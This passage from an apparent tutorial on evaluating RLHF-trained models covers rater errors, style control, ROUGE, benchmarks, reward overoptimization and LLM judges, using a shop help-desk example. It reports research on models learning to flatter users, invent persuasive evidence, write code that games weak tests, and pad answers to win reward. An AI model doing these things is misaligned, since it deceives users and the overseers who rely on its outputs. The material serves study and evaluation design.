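Crowdworkers reported errors in cautious responses at more than half the researchers' rate, but in authoritative responses at less than a tenth of it (2.2% versus 24.6%). That last gap is far too large to be chance. The researchers' figures rest on about 60 responses per instruction, so each has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, and the authoritative responses may not have contained more errors than the others. The researchers also concede that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased.

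Carelessness is unlikely to explain the missed errors. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of raters, Hosking and colleagues sometimes inserted a response to a different prompt, and raters scored it below the response shown with it more than 97% of the time. Raters were also told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for checking a pair of responses, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took less than three minutes.

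The earlier experiment also measured how much each kind of error affected a response's overall score. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 responses for ten kinds of error, and a separate group scored the same responses from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's material lowered it much less. But the analysis relied on the errors the first group noticed, and that group missed many, so the result doesn't prove that the raters cared little about truth.

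Raters gave higher overall scores to more assertive responses (a correlation of 0.68), although good responses may also seem more assertive because they are good. At the same perceived quality, Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command, which was trained on preference scores in a different way. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. However, the two models differed in many other respects, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

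### Imitating a better model's style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found a similar problem without using RLHF. They fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on people's conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitation models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

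However, broad imitation training didn't improve the base model's score on any of the targeted benchmarks the team tried, and sometimes lowered it. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10.

The style had changed a great deal. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time and the imitator with the most training data 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second response from ChatGPT itself. The share of responses with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitator explained a machine-learning algorithm in ChatGPT's format, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong.

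The study doesn't establish how often the crowdworkers were mistaken, because they judged responses to chat prompts and the benchmarks used other questions. The 70% also includes ties. Natural Questions counts only exact matches, so a model that has learned to chat may lose points for the form of its answer, and the researchers attribute part of the decline to a mismatch between conversational training and the benchmarks. However, training on questions like those in the test raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score to 27, so the low scores resulted from the imitation data rather than a fixed limit of the model. A high win rate on general chat prompts is therefore probably weak evidence that a model has gained knowledge.

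### Agreeing with the user

Raters may also share a liking for responses that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 response pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether the response matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the human preference from those features:

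P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ α_i φ_i )

Here φ_i is +1, 0 or −1 depending on which response shows feature i more, and α_i is the weight of that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out preferences, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that probability.

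In a second experiment, the team showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who had stated a misconception. One reply argued persuasively that the user was right, and the other corrected the user and explained why. Five people judged the pair of replies for each of 266 misconceptions, without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

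The researchers deliberately made the test severe by telling a model to deceive people and selecting the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary sycophantic replies would probably fool fewer raters. "Harder" claims were those that Claude 2 rated more likely to be true, and some of the hardest are arguable, such as the claim that people are living through an epidemic of sleep loss. The researchers acknowledge that a few of their misconceptions may be true.

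The effect of training on such preferences was mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic beforehand. Using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of several responses reduced two forms of sycophancy, though a version prompted to value truth did better. Human preferences therefore probably contribute to sycophancy, but they are not the only cause.

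Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared stages of training using 13 versions of open models from five families. When the user objected to an answer, base models rarely dropped it, but every version with later training did so to some extent. If the objection named an alternative answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Some of them had only been through supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't single out RLHF as the cause.

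An evaluator who shows raters one question and one reply can't observe this behavior. She needs some conversations in which the customer wrongly objects to a correct answer. She should also ask raters whether the reply seemed sycophantic, because *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on sycophancy doesn't evaluate how people perceive it. A later section describes how a sycophantic update to GPT-4o reached users in 2025.

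### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

All of these studies leave open whether RLHF itself makes raters worse at spotting errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this directly by having people judge the same kind of model before and after training. They distinguish three rewards:

- The true reward is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer.
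- The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time.
- The training reward is an automatic stand-in for that verdict, such as a reward model's score.

RLHF raises the training reward, which comes from a model that imitates human raters. If that model shares the raters' weaknesses, their scores can rise too while the true quality of the responses stays the same.

For question answering, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and groups of three to five people without time limits had established the correct answers. For programming, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, an average of 34.

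The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models using PPO. In one question-answering experiment, the reward came from a model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments; in another, it came from a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers had too little human data to train a reward model for programming. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in its set.

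Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments. They judged responses to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written each one.

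| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong responses accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

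Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse after training than if they had tossed a coin. If every wrong answer were equally convincing, a majority of five evaluators would have accepted 33% of wrong answers before training and 77% after. A larger panel would have made fewer mistakes than a single evaluator before training and more mistakes afterward.

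Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the first experiment, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so less effort doesn't explain the result either.

The trained model's arguments were more consistent than the earlier model's, and its invented evidence was more relevant. In one case, an evaluator cited its made-up economic statistics as the reason for agreeing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test.

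### How far the result applies

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering model was trained on passages cut so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the examples didn't contain the information needed to answer. The reward models were given no passage at all, so they had no way to check whether an answer was correct. The question-answering model therefore couldn't learn to be right, and a persuasive argument was almost the only thing left to reward.

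When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model under the original conditions, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They let it reason before answering and gave the full passages to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used Llama 3.1 but cut the passages as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

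The critics accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming experiment, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. These limits could have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read, but the critics didn't retrain the model to test this. The original researchers replied that truncation and limited information are part of a realistic setup, although Chandna and colleagues note that the paper never mentions them.

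The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to persuade without being able to find the answer. We can't tell from them how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where developers try to give a model the material it needs, or whether larger models behave the same way. The shop's risk is greatest if the developers train the help-desk model on customers' approval without giving it the returns policy.

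### Remedies for raters

Each remedy below addresses a different fault, so the evaluator should first find out why her raters are missing errors.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference answers | Raters don't know the correct answer | Many requests have no single correct answer |
| More time | Raters can't read all the material | Time doesn't supply missing knowledge |
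| Search or test tools | Raters can't verify a claim by reading | Raters may skip the checks or run only easy ones |
| Domain experts | Only a specialist would notice the error | They are expensive, and other raters can outvote them |
| Separate questions for correctness and style | A pleasant tone outweighs a false claim | An overall impression can affect both answers |
| Style control | Length or formatting wins votes | It can remove real improvements |

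The studies above suggest these remedies more than they test them. Wen and colleagues' passages would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so a three-minute limit made some errors almost inevitable. More time should help there, but Wen and colleagues didn't compare time limits. Gudibande and colleagues recommended domain experts and harder prompts but didn't test either.

Raters can still miss errors when they have tools to check responses. Hosking and colleagues' raters could search the web but missed most factual errors. Wen and colleagues' programmers could run tests, but they wrote simple ones, much like those the model had learned to pass. A check is more useful if training didn't reward the model for passing it. A programmer could use a large set of tests that the developers had kept out of training, and the shop could compare every refund promise with its policy.

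Asking raters separate questions also needs some care. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters a response to the wrong prompt, the raters correctly called it irrelevant but also marked it as less factual, although the mismatch gave them no reason to. Raters who checked for errors before giving an overall score gave scores that followed the errors more closely, so checking first probably helps, but the overall score is then no longer independent of the error check.

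The shop's evaluator can also hide the responses' tone from the person who checks the facts. She lists the factual claims from both models' responses in neutral wording, such as "refund arrives within 24 hours", and shuffles them. A colleague who knows the policy marks each claim true or false. Other raters judge tone and clarity from the full responses. The evaluator then applies her order of priority, under which a response that makes a false statement about an order or refund loses, however many people liked it.

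She can also measure whether her raters have become easier to fool. For each model, she takes the responses that the policy check found wrong and calculates the share that ordinary raters had accepted as correct. She needs many wrong responses. With 40 from each model, the difference between the two shares has a margin of error of about 21 points, so she would barely detect a rise from 41% to 65%.

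### Style control

Length and formatting are easier to measure than confidence, which makes a statistical correction possible. Hosking and colleagues' raters preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem, and in VibeCheck's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, heavier formatting went with winning. (Reward models and LLM judges have a length bias of their own, which later sections cover.) Arena's style control adds such features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

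log odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + Σ β_k d_k

Here d_k is the difference between the two responses on feature k, such as length or the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and β_k is how strongly that feature is associated with votes. The β values and the models' scores θ are estimated together. The scores then predict how often each model would win if the two responses had the same length and formatting.

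Suppose the shop's tuned model wins 62% of 400 decisive comparisons. It wins 66% of the 300 in which its response was longer and 50% of the 100 in which it was shorter. For simplicity, let d be +1 when the tuned model's response is longer and −1 when it is shorter. The log odds of a win are 0.66 in the first group and 0 in the second. Equal length is d = 0, halfway between the groups, where the estimated log odds are 0.33 and the win rate is 58%. On this estimate, the tuned model would still lead at equal length, but by less than in the raw votes.

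The evaluator could make this estimate only because the tuned model sometimes wrote the shorter response. If its responses had been longer by the same amount in all 400 pairs, she could not have used the votes to separate the effect of length from the effect of training. Arena has an advantage here because it compares hundreds of models with different habits.

The correction also assumes that longer responses don't win for some other reason linked to length. Suppose RLHF has taught the help-desk model to include the returns address, which customers need and which adds 20 words. The address makes responses both longer and more useful, so the formula attributes some of the resulting wins to length. Style control would then remove a real improvement. It can also miss a fault, because it doesn't adjust for flattery, false confidence or invented evidence. The false promise of a refund within 24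 hours may well be shorter than an accurate explanation.

The evaluator can find out which case she has by taking 30 pairs in which the longer response won and asking someone who knows the customers to cross out every sentence a customer wouldn't need. If most of the extra text is crossed out, the 58% is probably closer to the truth. If most of it stays, she has good reason to keep the 62%. She could also ask both models for answers of at most 80 words and rerun the blinded test. That would compare them at similar lengths without the formula's assumptions, but it would be a fair test of the product only if the shop were willing to set the same limit on the answers it gives customers.

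## Word overlap, benchmarks and reward-model scores

Blinded tests and fact checks could take the shop's evaluator weeks, but her developers may finish a new version of the help-desk model every few days, so they will want a number that a computer can produce overnight. The usual choices are word overlap with a reference text, accuracy on questions with known answers, and a reward model's score. All three are quick and repeatable, but they measure different things, and none measures customer satisfaction.

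### Word overlap

ROUGE is a family of scores that compare a response with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. The simplest is ROUGE-1 recall:

ROUGE-1 recall = (reference words that also appear in the response) / (words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "the meeting was moved to Friday". The response "the meeting was not moved to Friday" contains all six of its words and scores 6/6, although it means the opposite. "They rescheduled it for the end of the week" means nearly the same as the reference but shares only the word "the". It scores 1/6, because a word that occurs once in the reference counts once, however often the response repeats it. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighboring words, hardly helps, because the response with "not" still contains four of the reference's five pairs.

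Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested ROUGE on early RLHF models' summaries of Reddit posts, using the posters' own summaries as references. Raters chose between two summaries of the same post, and the researchers calculated how often each automatic score favored the same one. Both summaries came from the same model, so a score couldn't do well just by favoring the better model's summaries. The table gives the results for models with 6.7 billion parameters.

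| Predictor of a rater's choice | Agreement on the SFT model's summaries | Agreement on the RLHF model's summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another rater | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Length | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

On the RLHF model's summaries, ROUGE agreed with raters no more often than chance. The reward model's agreement with raters fell too, but raters also seemed to agree less with one another (60.4%, with a margin of about 12 points), so the pairs had probably become harder to judge. The reward model still agreed with raters about as often as they agreed with one another.

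ROUGE also ranked the models in the wrong order. Raters much preferred the RLHF models, which scored slightly lower than the SFT models. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size.

Word-overlap scores can mislead partly because the reference summaries are flawed. On a set of news articles, raters gave the reference summaries an average of 5.54 out of 7 and the articles' first three sentences 6.23. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the opening sentences scored at least 3 points higher than the reference. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. A model that reproduced these references exactly would get a perfect overlap score despite these errors.

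ROUGE did even worse as a target. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, drawing up to 2,048 summaries of each post from an SFT model and keeping the one with the highest ROUGE score or the highest reward. As n grew, human preference for the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than for those chosen by the reward model.

### Benchmarks with known answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. One question in the DROP benchmark gives the age statistics of a city and asks which group was the second largest. The correct answer is "25 to 44", regardless of the response's tone.

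Such tests can reveal a loss of ability that raters don't notice. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on reading comprehension (DROP and SQuAD), choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) and translation from French. They reduced all of these declines by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning. The model then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lower on the others. Increasing the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, worked less well.

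Adding pre-training text to InstructGPT's training helped it keep more of GPT-3's abilities but hardly changed raters' preferences. An evaluator who had only the blinded test would have had no reason to choose the version that kept more of them. This makes sense because customers mostly asked for things that didn't depend on those abilities.

A lower score doesn't always mean a lost ability, though. DROP's marking rule is itself a form of word overlap. It combines recall with precision, the share of the response's words that appear in the reference, into a score called F1:

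F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The response "The second largest group was people aged 25 to 44" is correct, but only three of its ten words match the reference answer. On a simple word count, its recall is 1, its precision 0.3 and its F1 0.46. Ouyang and colleagues also cut off every response at the first line break, so a model that opened with a pleasantry on its own line would score zero. The evaluator should read some of the newly failed answers before she reports that the model has forgotten something.

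More recent post-training has also raised some scores and lowered others, as with the gains in school mathematics and the losses in predicting people's behavior mentioned earlier. A gain may come from practice on one kind of question and may not carry over to what customers ask.

The shop can write its own benchmark. Suppose the evaluator collects 200 questions about orders and refunds that the shop's policy answers. The SFT model gets 180 right (90%) and the tuned model gets 168 (84%). If she treated these as separate samples, the 6-point gap would have a margin of error of about 6.6 points and might be chance. But both models answered the same questions, so she can compare them on just the questions that only one model got right. If the SFT model alone was right on 20 and the tuned model alone on 8, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time, which is reasonable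 evidence that the tuned model is less accurate on such questions.

She still wouldn't know whether customers can follow the answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained models on large collections of public test tasks, and these models did clearly worse than InstructGPT on customers' prompts. A benchmark is most useful to her as a check that nothing has broken.

### What a rising reward curve measures

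During RLHF, developers watch a chart of the average reward, and they expect it to rise. It would also rise if they replaced the reward model with a program that counted exclamation marks, because the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely whatever earns the score. A rising curve means that the optimization works. (A flat one is more informative, since it usually means that something is broken.)

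The evaluator can use reward scores to predict a win rate, then test that prediction. By the formula in the first section, a response that scores 1.5 points higher should win 82% of comparisons. If the tuned model's responses typically score 1.5 points above the SFT model's but win only 58% of comparisons in a blinded test, the reward model overrates them.

Stiennon and colleagues trained several models against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and had raters compare the models' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, raters preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually preference fell as reward rose. Summaries from a heavily optimized model were long, poor and full of quirks, though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

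Reward scores can still help with limited tasks, such as choosing among SFT models. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward score predicted human preference among their SFT models better than the loss on held-out examples did. Those models had not been trained to raise the reward, so training had not distorted the score.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and falls as training continues. Human votes would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. The gold model labeled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

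Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R(d) the average gold score, which starts at 0. The curves that fitted best were:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it.

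For best-of-n, the slope of the gold-score curve is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). If a = 1.2 and b = 0.3, the peak is at d = 2, with a gold score of 1.2. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the evaluator can convert d into a number of responses, n. The table uses these invented values of a and b and assumes that the proxy score rises by 1.3 for each unit of d.

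| Responses drawn per prompt | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| About 150 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

A developer who saw only the proxy score would pick the last row, which is no better than choosing from six responses.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, that is about 7.4, or a KL divergence of about 55, compared with 4 in the best-of-n example. These constants are invented too, but Gao and colleagues did find that both improvement and decline take far more KL divergence under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. A model trained with reinforcement learning can therefore still be improving at a KL value well past the best-of-n peak. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

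The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is real quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the share of any gain that is real is:

real share = (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

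In the previous section's example of picking the best of 16 responses, quality had a variance of 1 and the score's error had a variance of 0.25, so 80% of the winner's lead in score reflected real quality. That share stays the same however strong the selection, so real quality would keep rising, but more slowly than the score. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the responses move away from those in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better, which keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

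Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score that training could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. Its effect was like that of stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined the effect of data more closely, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for their smallest proxy, so the exact form is uncertain, but returns diminish with either curve. They optimized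 by selecting or reweighting existing responses, and haven't yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a model.

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and similar methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4, and the reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates well.

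All of these curves use a model's scores in place of human judgments. Gao and colleagues give an example of what can result, using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado, and the gold model gave it a much lower score. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it above the sponge. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts, and the gold model also makes mistakes. The experiment also leaves out the mistakes of human raters, whom RLHF can also mislead, as the previous section described.

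### Length as a source of reward

Length is a known weakness of reward models. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries by editing them, then checked whether their reward models preferred the edited versions. When the edit made a summary longer, people and the larger reward model each preferred it 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time and the larger reward model only 66% (the paper's main text gives 63%).

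A model trained against such scores can earn reward by writing more, and Stiennon and colleagues' RLHF models did write longer summaries. They estimated that length explained about a third of the larger RLHF model's advantage over its SFT model. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, 5 points less than before. The task also capped summaries at 48 tokens, and the effect can be much larger without a cap. Gao and colleagues mention other experiments in which optimized models wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) studies length in RLHF.

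When Rafailov and colleagues tried to reduce overoptimization by penalizing length during training, it persisted and may have become worse. A model that can no longer raise its score by writing more may learn to exploit another weakness in the score.

The shop's evaluator can estimate how much of a reward gain comes with length by computing the gain only on prompts where the two models' responses differ in length by no more than five words. If the average gain is 1.5 points over all prompts and 0.4 on these, length probably accounts for much of it. As with style control, the longer responses might deserve some of their extra reward, so she should read a few before dismissing that extra reward.

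### A second reward model

Developers can score the tuned model with a held-out reward model, one not used in training. This helps only with errors that the two reward models don't share.

Suppose each reward model's score is the sum of real quality (standard deviation 1), an error that both models share (0.5) and an error of its own (0.5). A developer draws 16 responses and keeps the one that the first model scores highest. On average, that response scores 2.16 points above the mean on the first model and 1.80 on the second, but its real quality is only 1.44 points above the mean. Using the second model's score therefore removes half of the overestimate. The other half remains because it comes from the shared error, such as a tendency of both models to overrate long responses.

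Reward models trained on different raters may well learn similar preferences. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The small gap suggests that the models learned more than the quirks of a few people. It also suggests that a reward model trained on different raters would have learned much the same preferences, probably including the mistaken ones. Gao and colleagues give the correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real raters.

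A held-out reward model should therefore differ from the first in more than its random seed. The developers can build it on another base model, with labels from people who checked the facts. They should also train it on responses from the tuned model, because it will have to score responses like those. Once they use its score to choose among 20 saved versions of the help-desk model, it is no longer fully held out.

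Fresh labels can also improve the training itself. If developers divide training into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra b × d × log k in the final gold score. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which the researchers hadn't tested.

### Reward-model accuracy and the model it trains

Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy before relying on it. *RewardBench* (2024) provides prompts with one chosen and one rejected response, and a reward model is right when it scores the chosen one higher. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test with new prompts from people, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it on average. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the test has 1,865 cases, nearly all with one good response and three bad ones. Some of the drop may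 come from this format. If a reward model ranks the good response above any one bad response 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will rank the good response first of four only 73% of the time.

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark matters here only if it predicts how good the trained model will be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick and colleagues, 2024) compared benchmark scores with the results of actual RLHF training. Among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with a worse trained model. The researchers offer their own benchmark instead, with 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses. One part tests agreement with human preferences, and the other, according to *S2J* (2025), uses questions with verifiable answers from benchmarks such as MATH.

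Malik and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench 2 are highly correlated with later performance. The two findings are compatible because they concern different tests. A benchmark can also correlate strongly with later performance across a wide range of reward models but rank the best few unreliably. Developers can therefore use such a benchmark more safely to reject a bad reward model than to choose between two good ones.

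Accuracy can mislead because it counts all errors equally, even though training can exploit some more easily than others. Two reward models might each be right on 90% of pairs, but one makes scattered mistakes while the other is wrong whenever a response confidently promises something false. Training will barely exploit the scattered mistakes, but it may soon fill the help desk's responses with confident false promises. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes that training a good model often doesn't require a perfect reward model.

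Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs were equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. But these reward models all had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, so they may have had similar weaknesses. Public reward models differ much more from one another.

No public benchmark measures the accuracy most relevant to the shop, which is how often the reward model agrees with raters when the tuned model wrote both responses. The evaluator can measure this by having her raters compare 200 such pairs. If the reward model agreed with raters on 72% of pairs from the SFT model but agrees on only 55% now, its score is poor evidence about the tuned model, because 200 pairs give a margin of error of 7 points and the 55% could be chance. She should also give some of the pairs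 to two raters. If the raters now agree with each other only 56% of the time, the tuned model's responses may have become too alike for anyone to rank, and the low accuracy isn't necessarily due to a flaw in the reward model.

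## Language models as judges

Unlike a reward model, whose standard is set in training, an LLM judge follows a standard written in its prompt. The shop's evaluator can therefore give it the instructions she wrote for her raters and have verdicts on 200 pairs of responses by the next morning. How far she can trust those verdicts depends on how she collects them and, even more, on the question she asks.

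### One judgment, step by step

A customer writes that his kettle arrived broken and asks whether he can exchange it. In her prompt to the judge, the evaluator includes his message, the shop's returns policy and the two models' replies, labeled A and B. She repeats the criteria and order of priority from her raters' instructions and allows a tie. She also asks for a short explanation, followed by a verdict in a fixed format that a script can read.

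She includes the policy because a judge may otherwise accept whatever the replies claim. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 judge answers to ten math questions, once with the answers in each order. In 14 of the 20 judgments, it called a wrong answer correct. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems on its own, but the answers in the prompt misled it. It failed 6 times when the prompt told it to work out its own answer before judging, and 3 times when the researchers had it solve the problem separately and gave it that solution as a reference.

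The script sends each prompt twice, with the replies swapped the second time. A model wins the pair only if the judge prefers its reply in both orders, and anything else counts as a tie. Suppose the results for 200 pairs are:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Pairs | Counts as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned model both times | 96 | Win |
| SFT model both times | 52 | Loss |
| Whichever reply came first | 40 | Tie |
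| Tie both times | 12 | Tie |

If ties count as half wins, the tuned model's win rate is (96 + 52/2) / 200, or 61%. With the same judge, it would have been 71% if the evaluator had always put the tuned model's reply first, and 51% if she had always put it second. The margin of error is about 6 points, based on the 200 prompts rather than the 400 verdicts.

She should report the 40 contradictory pairs separately from the 12 ties. The judge rated the replies equally good in the ties, but in the contradictory pairs it picked a winner each time, and which reply won depended on the order. Judging each pair only once, in a random order, takes half as many judgments and gives the same win rate on average, but it doesn't show how often the order mattered.

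If the customer and the help desk exchanged several messages, the whole conversation should go into one prompt. When Zheng and colleagues split a two-part conversation across two prompts, GPT-4 sometimes mixed up which model had given which earlier answer.

The judge can also score each reply on its own. Excluding ties, GPT-4's separate scores matched people's choices about as well as its direct comparisons did, but scoring produced more ties. Scores are convenient for ranking many models, though they may shift with a different judge.

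### The original case for judges

Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and roleplay. They collected answers from six models, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing the answers. The table shows how often two judges agreed when comparing answers to the first part of each question.

| Pair of judges | Ties counted | Ties excluded |
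| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Two random guessers | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another, but this doesn't make it a better judge than a person. In the earlier example of pure taste, two people agreed 72% of the time, while a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with a randomly chosen person 83% of the time.

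The 85% also leaves out the harder cases. It covers only 859 of 1,343 comparisons, because the researchers dropped those that either the person or GPT-4 called a tie, and those in which GPT-4's verdicts were inconsistent when they swapped the order of the responses. Agreement ranged from about 70% for the models closest in quality to nearly 100% for those far apart. The six models ranged from a raw LLaMA base model to GPT-4, so agreement is likely to be nearer 70% when an evaluator compares two neighboring releases.

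When people read GPT-4's explanations for judgments they disagreed with, they called the explanations reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have pointed out things people had missed, or they may simply have been persuasive.

The same study tested for three biases that later work has kept returning to.

To test for position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that neither answer should be consistently better. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on 65% of the pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-3.5 on 46% and an early Claude on 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. The test was hard, because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart.

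In one test of length bias, researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list before the original, making each answer longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and Claude judged the padded version better 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" could not determine whether language models favor their own answers when judging, a bias known as self-preference. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges gave it, and Claude gave itself one about 25% higher. But both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself.

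### What a 2026 audit found

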